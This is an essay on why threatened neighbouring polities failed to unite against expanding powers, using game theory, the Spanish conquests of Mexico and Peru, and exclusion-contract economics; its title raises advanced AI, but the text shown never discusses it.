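# Divide and rule: why threatened neighbours failed to unite, and whether humanity would do the same facing advanced AI

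## What is divide and rule, and what problem did threatened neighbours face?

Divide and rule is a policy of gaining or keeping power by preventing opponents from acting together. The phrase translates the Latin *divide et impera*; "divide and conquer", the more common form in the United States, appeared in English around 1600. Writers on empire use the idea to explain how fairly small invading forces repeatedly subdued regions whose polities could together have fielded far more soldiers. A polity is any self-governing community, such as a city-state, a confederacy or a modern state.

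Tacitus described the idea in about AD 98 in *Agricola*, a biography of his father-in-law, the general who led the Roman army in Britain. He wrote that Rome's greatest advantage over the island's strong peoples was their failure to act together. Two or three of their states rarely met to ward off a common danger, and so "while they fight singly, all are conquered."

This is a fair account of how Rome won. An army that fights its enemies one at a time only has to be stronger than the strongest of them, not all of them combined. But it doesn't explain why the Britons seldom united. Tacitus adds that kings had once ruled them and that chieftains now split them into factions. That mostly raises the question of why the factions didn't unite, since a chieftain with a rival next door could still see the legions coming. Tacitus also wrote "seldom", not "never", so there must be some reason they united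 on some occasions and not on others.

The remark also doesn't show that union would have saved them. Later in the same book, the peoples of the far north, "convinced at length that a common danger must be averted by union", exchanged embassies and treaties and gathered more than 30,000 men at Mons Graupius, where they lost. But according to World History Encyclopedia, the Roman line did not advance after the battle, Agricola withdrew south, and Rome never conquered what is now Scotland. It is hard to tell whether the northerners' union had anything to do with that. Tacitus never went to Britain, and he got some of his information from Agricola, whose reputation the book served.

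### Divisions made, found and merely present

Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, describe "divide and rule" as "a placeholder for a complex of ideas" and complain that people use it loosely. One reason is that the phrase covers divisions that the newcomer (the expanding outside power) created, divisions that it found and used, and divisions that would have defeated the neighbours whatever it did.

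Tacitus gives an example of each. The Romans gave some British states to a king named Cogidumnus, who stayed loyal to them for the rest of his life. The gift gave him a new reason to oppose a revolt by his neighbours, so Rome created this division. In Ireland a faction drove out a local king, and Agricola took him in and kept him "under the semblance of friendship" until he could be of use. That quarrel was entirely Irish, and Agricola only meant to profit from it. The division into chieftains and factions in Tacitus's famous remark did not depend on Roman policy either. The legions would have met the same separate armies if they had simply marched from one territory to the next.

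To tell these apart, we would need to know whether the neighbours would have combined without the newcomer's policy. Nobody can test that, and historians draw different conclusions from the same facts. On British India, the jurist Markandey Katju wrote in 2013 that Hindus and Muslims had lived without animosity until 1857, after which British officials paid clerics on each side to preach against the other. The historian John Keay thinks the divisions came first, and quotes the Indian politician Muhammad Ali's remark that "we divide and you rule". Keay argues that only British rule had united India politically, so there was no whole to divide, and the British had to recognise and accommodate divisions that already existed.

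There is a theoretical reason to expect conquerors to find divisions more often than they create them: fighting among subjects uses up wealth that a conqueror could otherwise take. In a model by the political scientist Brenton Kenkel, discussed on the academic weblog Duck of Minerva, conquerors generally have no incentive to create or encourage divisions, and divide and conquer is only a second-best response to a situation they would rather change. This reasoning is most persuasive for a newcomer that already rules and wants revenue. A newcomer that still has to win its battles stands to gain much more from its enemies' quarrels. In his history of the war in Gaul, Julius Caesar says he urged Diviciacus, a leader of the allied Aedui, to help keep the enemy's contingents apart so that the Romans would not have to fight so large a force at once.

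### Two games for two neighbours

It is harder to explain why neighbours who would all gain from acting together might still fail to. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which every member of a group would be better off if all did their part, but each has a reason not to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple versions of this problem, and the difference between them matters for anything an outsider or an ally might try.

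The tables model two polities, A and B, as a newcomer approaches both. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order and rough spacing matter. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B resists | B stands aside |
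|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A stands aside** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to resist, A gets 3 by joining in and 4 by standing aside, because B's army wears the newcomer down without any loss to A. If A expects B to stand aside, A gets 0 by resisting alone and 1 by standing aside too. A therefore stands aside whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, when joint resistance (opposing the newcomer at the same time and in concert) would have given each of them 3.

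The stag hunt is named after a scene in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origins of Inequality* (1755), which the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag* retells. Hunters stalk a stag together until one of them leaves to catch a hare, caring little that the others lose their prey. In the game, each player wants to cooperate if the other will, but loses by cooperating alone.

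| Stag hunt | B resists | B submits |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A submits** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is going to fight, A does better to fight too, because it gets 4 rather than 2. A hesitates because it might end up fighting alone. If A thinks B will resist with probability *p*, resisting is worth 4*p* on average and submitting is worth 2 for certain, so A resists only if *p* is at least one half. Two polities that both want to fight will therefore both submit if each thinks the other is only 40% likely to fight.

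Whether the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt table fits a given frontier depends largely on whether one polity protects the other by fighting alone. If the lone fight exhausts the newcomer, the bystander (a polity not yet under attack that must decide whether to help one that is) can gain by waiting, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the lone resister is conquered anyway, the bystander gains little by waiting. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, assume the second case in their model of conquest, so each victim does better by fighting together than by surrendering, and worse by fighting alone. Invented figures show how easily this can arise. Suppose a polity loses 10 if it is conquered and a further 2 if it fights, whatever the outcome, and the newcomer wins 90% of the time against one opponent and 50% of the time against two. The polity then loses 10 by surrendering,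 an average of 11 by fighting alone and an average of 7 by fighting jointly, which is the ordering of the stag hunt.

The two problems call for different remedies. In the stag hunt, each side needs assurance that the other will fight, and talk can provide some of it. A polity that plans to submit gets 2 whatever its neighbour does, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to fight, and its neighbour has reason to believe the promise. Letting one polity move first works better. Once B sees A fighting, B joins because it prefers 4 to 2, and A fights because it expects this. Both remedies fail in a prisoner's dilemma. A polity that plans to stand aside does better if its neighbour fights (4 instead of 1), so it has reason to promise falsely that it will fight too, and seeing its ally already fighting makes staying home more attractive.

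Changing the payoffs can help there, for instance through hostages or a treaty with penalties that someone can enforce. Where no authority exists to enforce promises, repeated dealings may help. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses reciprocity over repeated encounters and ways "to lengthen the shadow of the future", meaning the weight that later dealings have in today's choice. Suppose the two polities in the table will face the same choice again with probability *d*, and each resists for as long as the other has always done so. Loyalty is then worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Deserting brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Loyalty is worth at least as much as deserting if *d* is at least one third.

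That is not a demanding number, but the argument fits conquest poorly. A polity that has lost its army cannot punish the ally that abandoned it, and if both expect the coming war to settle matters for good, *d* is close to zero. An unconditional pledge of help can also rescue an alliance or ruin it, depending on which game the allies are in. *The Game Theory of the European Union Versus the Pax Romana* (Weiss and Agassi, 2021) observes that the best reply to a partner who always cooperates is to defect every time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but to cooperate in the stag hunt.

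### What an outsider can do to each game

The newcomer may also try to stop the neighbours from cooperating. Posner and colleagues add to these games an outside party that the players' cooperation would harm. They sort its options by tool (paying bribes, imposing penalties or sabotaging communication) and by game (the stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma that repeats with no fixed end). The payoffs in the tables give a sense of how strong each tool is.

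In the stag hunt, a small bribe can be enough to stop the polities from uniting. If the newcomer adds 1 to the reward for submitting, each polity has to be 75% sure that its neighbour will resist, up from 50%, before resisting is worthwhile. If the newcomer offers an extra 3 to A alone, A gets 5 by submitting, more than the 4 from a joint victory. A submits, and B then submits for the ordinary 2 because it can't win alone, so the newcomer gets both polities by bribing one. This is a discriminatory offer, one that gives one opponent better terms than another so that they will not act together. The newcomer may not even have to pay the bribe. Suppose it promises the extra 3 to any polity that submits while its neighbour is still resisting. A polity now gets 5 by deserting a loyal ally and 4 by standing by it, so neither can count on the other. Both submit, and the newcomer pays nothing extra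 because neither has met the condition. The offer has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. All this assumes that the polities believe the newcomer's promises, and they may have good reason not to.

Penalties make each polity more afraid of resisting alone. If the newcomer threatens to treat a lone resister so harshly that its outcome falls from 0 to −2, each polity needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will resist, up from half. Cutting communication stops neighbours from reassuring each other through messages and visits. The payoffs stay the same, but if confidence then falls below the threshold, two willing allies give up.

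In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same tools reduce the long-term value of loyalty. A one-off bribe of 1 for desertion raises the minimum chance of another round needed to sustain loyalty from a third to a half. A one-off bribe of 3, or a penalty of 1 on each resister in every round, raises it to two thirds. Sabotaged communication does a different kind of damage, because allies can punish only the desertions they detect. According to Oye, reciprocity requires the ability to distinguish cooperation from defection. Without it, a traitor may escape notice, and a false rumour may lead loyal allies to punish each other.

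None of these tools is wrong in itself. Posner and colleagues apply their taxonomy to antitrust law as well as to imperialism, and ask when dividing people makes society better off. A regulator also divides and conquers when it tempts one member of a price-fixing ring to inform on the rest.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

The tables give a polity two choices, but real polities had at least one more, which was to join the newcomer. International relations scholars call it balancing when a state joins others against the most threatening power, and bandwagoning when it joins that power for safety or a share of the gains. Britons were on both sides at Mons Graupius, since Agricola's force included some whose loyalty had been tested over years of peace.

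Whether states tend to balance or bandwagon matters a good deal to a bystander. Schweller (1994) contrasts the two cases in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. If states tend to balance, a local aggressor soon meets local opposition, and a prudent power can limit its commitments to places where its core interests are at stake. If they tend to bandwagon, a small disturbance can spread through the whole system, as each success brings another state over to the aggressor's side. But a bystander who relies on others to balance is free-riding, which means benefiting from a defence that it leaves to them, and if every bystander does this, nobody balances.

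The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) that the distribution of capabilities alone is a poor predictor of which side a state will take, because it leaves out other important factors. In *The origins of alliances*, a study centred on the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, he concluded that states balance against threats, not simply against power, and that they do so more often than they side with the threatening state. By this standard, Tlaxcala, the Mexican polity that allied itself with Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs, was balancing if its leaders feared the Aztecs more than the Spanish.

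Walt also allowed for exceptions. According to Wikisum's *The Origins of Alliances*, a set of notes on his book, states may bandwagon when no allies are available or when the war is already in progress. The notes add that members of a balancing alliance are naturally credible because each is defending itself, whereas a strong power has to make sacrifices to convince weaker partners that it will not turn on them later. The strong power faces a commitment problem, meaning that it cannot make a believable promise because it will later have both the power and a motive to break it. The claim about balancing alliances seems too broad. It holds in the stag hunt, where an ally wants to fight if it expects others to join, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where self-interest makes the ally unreliable.

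Several separate causes, then, could have kept threatened neighbours apart, and they affect the games in the tables in different ways. Older rivalries can make joint victory unattractive. A polity that values it at only 1, because its worst enemy would survive too, will submit in the stag hunt even if it is certain of the other's help. Competition for the newcomer's favour raises the reward for submitting or joining. Free-riding requires a temptation to defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but distrust can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt even when nobody is tempted. Che and colleagues list conflicting interests, free-riding and failures of coordination as the standard explanations, and add doubt about the aggressor's aims. A bystander may understand the value of a common defence and still stay out because it cannot tell whether it will be attacked next.

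## Did the neighbours regard themselves as one side?

Many historians of the Spanish conquests in the Americas think it is a mistake to ask why threatened neighbours failed to unite, because doing so assumes that they faced a common threat. Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, a study of a general from Tlaxcala, concludes that when Hernán Cortés marched on the Aztec capital there were no "Indian versus Spanish interests", "only Tlaxcaltec interests, Aztec interests, Acolhua interests, and so on." The invaders used "Indian" for everyone they met, and the category came to matter only after the conquest, when colonial officials governed and taxed people under that name.

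If the neighbours were not one side, the Tlaxcalans were not traitors for helping Cortés, as Mexicans have often called them. Juárez (2020), in *La que pudo haber sido traición*, asks whom they could have betrayed, since they had no friendship with the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan who led the Aztec empire. In Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall call attachment to one's own small polity "micropatriotism". Restall has since begun to doubt even the phrase "native allies", according to Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, because in many cases local leaders forged the alliances. One Mixtec ruler, a relative of the Mexica emperor, agreed with Cortés in 1520 to conquer the lands to the south in the Spanish king's name. Navarrete (2021), in *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores*, writes that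 he did it without any Spaniards.

The Spaniards were not one people either. The Benson Latin American Collection's *Invasion of Mexico* lists Castilians, Galicians and Flemings among them, so people can evidently fight side by side without a common identity. They can also fight each other while serving the same king, as happened in 1520 when a second Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés and he defeated it.

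### A danger without a shared name

The objection therefore shows that the Tlaxcalans weren't traitors, but not that they chose wisely. Two farmers who detest each other still share a danger if they live below the same cracked dam. Likewise, the players in a stag hunt can gain by cooperating without a common identity.

Once the Mexica were in danger themselves, they sought an alliance with the Tarascans, whose kingdom lay to their west and who had beaten them in about 1477 and again in 1517. *Los tarascos rivales de Tenochtitlan* (Paredes Martínez, 2023) reconstructs the events from a chronicle of 1541 that drew on Tarascan priests and nobles. Soon after the Spanish landing, the Mexica emperor Moctezuma sent ten messengers to ask the Tarascan king, Zangua, for troops. Zangua replied that his captains were away on campaign, but he sent interpreters back with the messengers to see whether the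 story was true. The Mexica took the interpreters by canoe to Texcoco, led them up a hill, showed them the plain where the strangers were, and proposed that the two armies approach from different sides and kill them all.

Zangua, the Tarascan ruler, refused to help the Mexica. He said the two peoples were always at war, and he suspected that the Mexica, having failed to conquer some of his towns, meant to lure his men to their deaths. When the Mexica sent more envoys, he had them sacrificed. He died in the autumn of 1520 of smallpox, which had come with the second Spanish force. His successor turned down another appeal and also sacrificed the envoys who brought it. The Tarascans eventually surrendered to Spain.

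The chronicle gives no exact dates and seems to confuse some of the embassies, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody in 1519 could imagine a common cause. There are signs that Zangua was inclined to accept the proposal at first. He seems to have understood it and decided that the people making it were more dangerous than the people it was aimed at.

### Tlaxcala chooses

Tlaxcala, about 100 kilometres east of Tenochtitlan, was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king. According to Hassig, two of the provinces had most of the power. Ocotelolco, under King Maxixcatzin, had the main market, and Tizatlan controlled the army. Tizatlan's king, Xicotencatl the Elder, was old and blind, so his son, Xicotencatl the Younger, commanded the troops and did most of the ruling.

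Tlaxcala was surrounded by peoples who paid tribute to the Mexica, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*. The Mexica also cut it off from their trade routes and from necessities such as cotton and salt, according to *Isabel Bueno*, El País's interview with the historian. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Navarrete describes a stalemate that was bad for Tlaxcala but that neither side had the strength or will to break, after almost a century of wars fought more for captives than for victory. Some think the Mexica could have overrun Tlaxcala easily and preferred not to. Hassig calls Tlaxcala's position "precarious and, ultimately, hopeless", and it was getting worse because Cholula, a city one day's march away, had switched to the Mexica side a year or two earlier.

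Even so, Tlaxcala's first response to Cortés was war. The Tlaxcalans placed a small party in the Spaniards' path, possibly to test their intentions. When the Spaniards charged it, a hidden force ambushed them. Navarrete (2019) counts between three and six large Tlaxcalan attacks over the next ten days, and at least five raids on nearby settlements by the Spaniards and their allies. Xicotencatl the Younger attacked at night with 10,000 men, because darkness would spoil the Spaniards' aim, but horsemen broke up his formations. By then more than 45 Spaniards were dead. Cortés had about 250 left, not all of them fit, along with about ten wounded horses and fewer than a hundred native warriors.

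Hassig thinks Cortés would inevitably have lost if the war had gone on. Navarrete agrees that the Tlaxcalans would have won had it not been for the surprise attacks on their villages. Instead, the council of kings decided to make peace. Contreras Martínez, in *La confrontación tlaxcalteca ante la Conquista*, questions the common belief that Tlaxcala gave in almost at once because it saw that fighting was useless. Giving in so quickly would be odd for a military society that had held off the Mexica for so long.

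Hassig's explanation is more plausible. Tlaxcalan losses were heavy, and the council had noticed what Spanish weapons could do. Armies in the region tried to break through each other's lines but rarely succeeded, because both sides fought the same way. A few hundred Spaniards who could break through reliably, fighting alongside a large Tlaxcalan army, might end the deadlock with the Mexica.

Even Tlaxcala, which did regard itself as one side, could not agree on who the enemy was, partly because its leaders were rivals. A victory over Cortés would have raised Xicotencatl's standing at Maxixcatzin's expense, and Maxixcatzin favoured peace. Xicotencatl ignored the council's repeated orders to stop fighting. He gave in only when the troops of Ocotelolco and of Huexotzinco, Tlaxcala's main ally, withdrew and left him with too few men. Hassig argues that whichever policy one rival had chosen, the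 other would almost certainly have opposed it.

The Spanish and the Tlaxcalans may have understood their agreement differently. Cortés's account describes a submission. In a passage that Fitch (2004) reproduces, he told his king that Xicotencatl had come with some fifty notables to ask for pardon and for admission to the royal service. The Tlaxcalans, however, gave the Spanish captains their rulers' daughters as wives, which was how kings in the region sealed alliances.

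Within weeks the expedition marched to Cholula, which wasn't on the way to Tenochtitlan, and killed its nobles in a courtyard. The Spaniards said they had discovered a plot. Hassig suspects that the Tlaxcalans brought the massacre about. This is conjecture, but Tlaxcala certainly benefited, because the massacre removed a hostile city as a threat, led to new rulers there who were probably kin to Maxixcatzin's family, and committed Cortés against the Mexica.

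### The Mexica offer and the death of Xicotencatl

The council had to choose again in 1520, after the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. The expedition had lost more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans, and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, where they were at their hosts' mercy. The new Mexica emperor, Cuitláhuac, sent envoys to Tlaxcala. According to *La alianza hispano tlaxcalteca* (Vázquez Morales, 2020), they asked the Tlaxcalans to forget past wrongs, join a common defence and kill the Spaniards while they were weak. In return they offered an alliance and the salt, cloth and gold that Tlaxcala had gone without.

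Xicotencatl the Younger favoured the Mexica envoys' offer of peace. Maxixcatzin answered that the Mexica wanted peace for their own benefit and would break their promises and attack Tlaxcala as soon as the Spaniards were gone. Then he called Xicotencatl a coward and a traitor and shoved him down some steps. The envoys went home without an agreement, and Tlaxcala renewed its alliance with Cortés on better terms. Maxixcatzin was describing a commitment problem, and Cortés's promises had the same weakness, though in 1520 he must have looked much less able to do harm than the Mexica.

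These speeches may be largely invented. Cortés, who wrote earliest, doesn't mention Xicotencatl's opposition. The first account of it came about 25 years later, and the most detailed, by the soldier Bernal Díaz del Castillo, almost 60 years later.

Díaz is also the main source for Xicotencatl's death. In the spring of 1521 Cortés summoned Tlaxcala's armies to Texcoco for the attack on Tenochtitlan. Díaz says that Xicotencatl crept away at night to seize power at home, and that Cortés sent men to catch and hang him. Hassig finds this hard to believe, because a man planning a coup would hardly have left his army behind, and a man planning to join the Mexica could have gone to Tenochtitlan, which was nearer than Tlaxcala. When many other allies went home after a defeat that June, Cortés punished nobody. The hanging suited both Cortés and Ocotelolco's commander, who was Xicotencatl's chief rival.

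Hassig goes further and argues that Xicotencatl was never fighting for a native cause. Smallpox had killed Maxixcatzin in December 1520 and left a boy of twelve or thirteen on the throne of Ocotelolco. Xicotencatl therefore had no serious opponent for about four months, yet he took no recorded action against the Spaniards. The argument against the official story is strong, but the claim about his motives is weaker because, by Hassig's own account, the records of Xicotencatl's life are scanty, and he may have taken action that nobody recorded.

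### How many people besieged Tenochtitlan?

The siege lasted 75 days and ended on 13 August 1521. Nobody knows how many people took part. Spanish writers often left their allies out. When they did count them, they tended to count captains, and Oudijk and Restall point out that a captain might lead either 200 or 400 men, so a total can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Native towns had a reason to exaggerate their numbers, because they later cited them when they asked the crown for rewards.

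Cortés gave his own figures in his third letter to the king, and the American Historical Association publishes extracts from it. Among modern writers, Navarrete (2021), in *El tamaño de la guerra de 1521*, estimates the size of the whole attacking force and warns that his figures are uncertain. Luis, in *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*, gives the highest count of Spaniards.

| Source | Spaniards | Allies |
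|---|---|---|
| Cortés, from the American Historical Association | 200 infantry in one camp, over 250 men on the ships | over 150,000 warriors on one day |
| Matthew and Oudijk | about 500 | at least 24,000 |
| Navarrete | no separate figure | most of about 100,000 attackers, with 20,000 to 30,000 porters and helpers |
| Luis | a few thousand | many times more than the Spaniards |

The figure of 500 Spaniards is probably too low, because one camp and the ships account for more than 450 and Cortés had another division at Coyoacán. The allied figures differ much more, but the allies far outnumbered the Spaniards on any of them. The ratio ranges from eight to one, with 3,000 Spaniards and 24,000 allies, to about 200 to one, with 500 Spaniards among 100,000 attackers. Navarrete puts the defenders at 40,000, so the Spaniards had no chance on their own.

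The Tlaxcalans were only part of this army. Many of the besiegers came from the Valley of Mexico, including from cities that the Mexica had ruled or been allied with, and they had their own reasons for joining. At Texcoco, one branch of the ruling family used the Spaniards to depose another. The lords of Chalco recovered positions that the Mexica had taken from them decades earlier. The coalition was also loose. Cortés wrote that some of the allies at Coyoacán had rebelled and gone over to the besieged city.

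### What Tlaxcala obtained and lost

Cortés had promised the Tlaxcalans a share of everything they helped to conquer, according to Diego Muñoz Camargo, a chronicler of mixed descent who wrote their history decades later. Juárez notes that royal decrees did grant them various privileges, and that Tlaxcalans who settled the north of New Spain also had privileges there and thought of themselves as conquerors. Carballo, in *Native conquistadors*, says that for the rest of the century they pressed for a degree of self-rule as a recognised "Indian Republic".

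But Tlaxcala had to keep petitioning the crown. Its government sent a set of paintings with a request for exemption from tribute, citing its military help. In a 1567 letter, it claimed that 20,000 of its men had fought in Spain's wars across the region. Petitioners had good reason to make the alliance look older and friendlier than it was. The pictures that accompany Muñoz Camargo's history show the people at the frontier welcoming Cortés with turkeys, but the Otomi, who lived on that frontier and fought him first, painted bearded horsemen cutting off heads.

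The service brought hardship. The siege kept Tlaxcala's farmers away from home as soldiers and cut its food supply. Campaigns continued for decades afterwards, and on one of them, to San Salvador, only 140 of 300 native soldiers came back. The privileges did not always last, either. Gallup-Diaz (2010), in *Review of Indian Conquistadors*, describes research on a Tlaxcalan community in Oaxaca that won a favoured position through its services and eventually lost it. In Guatemala, Matthew (2012), in *Memories of Conquest*, followed the descendants of other Mexican allies and found them "subjugated as Indians by the colonial system" but better off than their Maya neighbours. The category "Indian", which had meant nothing to their ancestors, now determined their legal position, and they put much effort into arguing that it should apply less to them than to others.

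### The Andes

The Spaniards arrived in Peru during a civil war. The Inca emperor Huayna Capac had died in the 1520s, and two of his sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, fought over the succession. Atahualpa had nearly won when Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, seized him at Cajamarca in November 1532. Atahualpa had Huascar killed, and the Spaniards executed Atahualpa the following year. Many of Huascar's supporters saw Pizarro as a liberator.

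Pizarro also found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered. The Cañari, in what is now Ecuador, had sided with Huascar and suffered terribly at Atahualpa's hands. Dyck notes that thousands of their warriors accompanied Sebastián de Belalcázar, one of Pizarro's captains, in the north. The Huanca of the central highlands gave Pizarro soldiers, porters and food, and later asked the Spanish crown to reward them.

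Manco, another of Huayna Capac's sons, was also Pizarro's ally at first and took the throne with his support. In 1536 he turned against the Spaniards and besieged them in Cuzco. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, thinks Manco would probably have destroyed them if they had had no Andean allies. Those allies numbered fewer than 1,000 at first and more than 4,000 after two of Manco's brothers and other nobles of his faction changed sides.

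The Inca case makes it hard to believe that neighbours failed to unite because they lacked a shared identity. The rival princes had the same father, language and gods, and their empire had already united the Andes, yet they still fought each other while the Spaniards were in the country. The empire had also made enemies as it grew, so a newcomer could recruit inside it. Historians know less about what these people were thinking than they do for Mexico, because few contemporaries recorded the last days of Inca rule and Spaniards who had taken no part in the conquest wrote most of the printed accounts.

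### A known enemy and an unknown guest

Invented numbers can illustrate the choice Tlaxcala's council faced in 1519. Suppose freedom from the Mexica blockade was worth 10 to Tlaxcala, continued encirclement 4, and subjection to anyone 0. Suppose also that an alliance with Cortés had a 60% chance of defeating the Mexica, and that failure meant subjection. Let *s* be the chance that the Spaniards would subjugate Tlaxcala after a victory. The expected value of the alliance was then 0.6 × (1 − *s*) × 10, or 6(1 − *s*).

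If the stalemate with the Mexica lasted, turning Cortés away was worth 4, and the alliance was better only if *s* was below one third. If there was an even chance that the stalemate would end in Mexica conquest, turning him away was worth only 2, and the alliance was better if *s* was below two thirds. So the decision depended as much on how long Tlaxcala could hold out as on how far it trusted the Spaniards. Destroying the expedition would have left Tlaxcala encircled as before, but with a smaller army.

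In September 1519, *s* can't have looked very large. The Spaniards were a few hundred battered men with no obvious way to rule anybody, and the council could not have foreseen the smallpox. It probably also misjudged Spanish rule. Carballo explains that a dominant city in the region took tribute from its subjects and left their politics and religion largely alone, whereas Spain was beginning to rule directly. If the council expected the milder kind of rule and valued it at 3 instead of 0, the alliance was worth accepting even with a lasting stalemate, provided *s* was a little under one half.

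On this evidence, Tlaxcala was balancing in Walt's sense. Its choice in 1520 is harder to defend. By then the council had seen the Spaniards kill the nobles of Cholula and massacre celebrants at a festival in Tenochtitlan, and the Mexica had made it a rival offer. But Tlaxcala had also given the Mexica much more to avenge.

### A mistake, a bad outcome or a partial success?

After Mexico became independent, patriotic writers made Xicotencatl a hero, and some later writers credit him with foreseeing what Spanish rule would do to native peoples. On this view, the alliance was a plain mistake that at least one Tlaxcalan recognised. This view relies heavily on hindsight and attributes motives to him that Hassig gives good reasons to doubt.

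Hassig and Carballo come closer to treating the alliance with Cortés as a reasonable bet that turned out badly. For Hassig, native rulers drew the Spaniards into their own older struggles and discovered "only too late" that Cortés had different concerns. Carballo's explanation is that the two sides meant different things by an alliance. Matthew leaves open whether the allies miscalculated. Those whose descendants she studied remembered the invasion of Guatemala as a joint enterprise and were proud of it. Similarly, Gallup-Diaz quotes the historian Florine Asselbergs, who says the makers of native paintings of the conquest saw themselves as "conquerors and victors rather than victims". According to Dyck, the historian Stefan Rinke thinks that some peoples' lives improved after the Mexica fell, though not for long.

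Siding with the Spanish in 1519 was probably a good bet for Tlaxcala, and it partly succeeded. Tlaxcala ended up worse off than when it was independent, but it did well compared with its neighbours. Navarrete estimates that war and disease killed at least half the people of Tenochtitlan in two years, and the Tarascans, who helped neither side, still ended up under Spanish rule.

Nobody knows how Tlaxcala would have fared if it had accepted the Mexica offer in 1520. The two armies could very likely have destroyed the Spaniards who lay wounded in Maxixcatzin's city. But Spain held the Caribbean islands and could send more ships, and smallpox had already reached the mainland. Joint resistance would have delayed the Spanish, perhaps for years, but the Tlaxcalans would still have had to live alongside the Mexica during that time.

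## Why did polities compete for the newcomer's favour?

Because the Mexica and Cortés both wanted Tlaxcala on their side in 1520, Tlaxcala got better terms from Cortés. But a newcomer can also make several polities compete for its favour, and they may then accept much less than they could have kept by resisting together.

### Buying two neighbours

Suppose A and B each keep 10 if both resist. A lone resister gets 0, and a polity that submits without a deal gets 4. The newcomer makes a discriminatory offer, promising A terms worth 11 in all if it stands aside. A accepts whatever it expects B to do, because 11 is more than the 10 it would get by resisting with B or the 0 it would get by resisting alone. B, now alone, would get 0 by fighting and 4 by submitting without a deal, so it settles for slightly more than 4. The newcomer has given up about 15 to gain what was worth 20 to A and B.

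The newcomer uses hardly any of its own resources to reward A. It lets A keep its 10, takes almost 6 from B, gives A 1 of that, and keeps the remaining nearly 5.

Equal offers would not work as well. If the newcomer offered each neighbour 7, both could refuse and keep 10 each, provided they trusted each other. To be sure of winning both with equal offers, the newcomer would have to offer each more than 10, which would leave it no profit.

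The newcomer has to pay 11 only if A trusts B completely. If A thinks B will sell with probability *q*, resisting is worth 10(1 − *q*) to A, and A will sell for anything above that or above the 4 it can have anyway, whichever is higher. A's price is 7 at a 30% chance of betrayal, and 4 at 60% or more. If each expects the other to sell first, the newcomer can buy them both for a little over 8.

| Situation | A's price | B's price | Total |
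|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offers, full trust | over 10 | over 10 | over 20 |
| Unequal offers, full trust | 11 | just over 4 | about 15 |
| Each expects the other to sell | just over 4 | just over 4 | about 8 |

The neighbours can have this fear without hating each other. Suppose they know that the newcomer will visit A first and B second. If A refuses, the newcomer can still profit by paying B 11, which would leave A with 4. A can foresee this, so it accepts slightly more than 4 on the first visit, and B then does the same. The newcomer wins both because it could afford to pay 11, though it never does.

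### From contracts to conquest

Economists developed this theory to explain contracts. Some lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago had argued that a monopolist could not profitably pay its customers to shun a competitor, because monopoly costs customers more than it earns the monopolist. A similar objection applies to buying off neighbours. If they value their independence more than the newcomer values ending it, they should be able to outbid the newcomer.

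*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) explained why this might not protect the customers. Suppose a monopolist has 100 customers and a competitor needs at least 15 to survive. The monopolist can keep the competitor out by signing 86 of them to exclusive contracts. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the monopolist may have to pay very little for the signatures.

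In another of their examples, each customer loses 14 from the monopoly, the monopolist gains only 10 per customer, and it needs 90 of the 100 customers to sign. Paying 14 for each signature would lose money, since it would cost 1,260 and bring in 1,000. But suppose the monopolist asks the customers one after another, in public, and has already paid for 70 signatures with money it can't get back. Another 20 signatures would cost 280 and secure a profit of 300 from the last 30 customers, so it would buy them. The next ten customers know this, and they sign for nothing because refusing would not prevent their loss. Once it is clear that the scheme will succeed, even the first 70 have no reason to hold out for money.

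Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied such deals more generally and found that banning unequal terms reduces dealing when each person is more willing to deal if others do. The ban has little or no effect when people are less willing to deal if others do. The neighbours in the example are in the first situation, since B is much more willing to settle once A has.

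It may not matter to the newcomer which neighbour gets the better terms. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) explains Segal's theory with two identical agents, one of whom receives 2 and the other 1, and the choice between them is arbitrary. So a polity can't count on being favoured, even if it has every quality the newcomer wants, and it has reason to make its offer early.

If the neighbours differ in strength, the order in which the newcomer buys their support matters. Suppose A could keep 6 by fighting alone, while B would still get 0. The newcomer must offer a little over 10 to A and 4 to B if it buys A first, but a little over 10 to B and 6 to A if it buys B first. In theory, then, it should buy the stronger polity first, yet Cortés allied himself with the weaker Tlaxcala against the Mexica. One likely reason is that the stronger polity had the most to seize, and the newcomer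 could use some of it to pay everyone else.

### When the neighbours do the bidding

*Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2007) applied the theory to a defendant who settles separately with people who could share the cost of suing. *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs* (Rutkowski and Stremitzer) gives an example in which two plaintiffs would win $3 each in a trial that costs them $4 in total. If they split the cost, each makes $1. If one settles, the other would have to pay the whole $4 to win $3. The defendant can therefore settle with one of them for slightly more than $1, and the other will drop the case for nothing.

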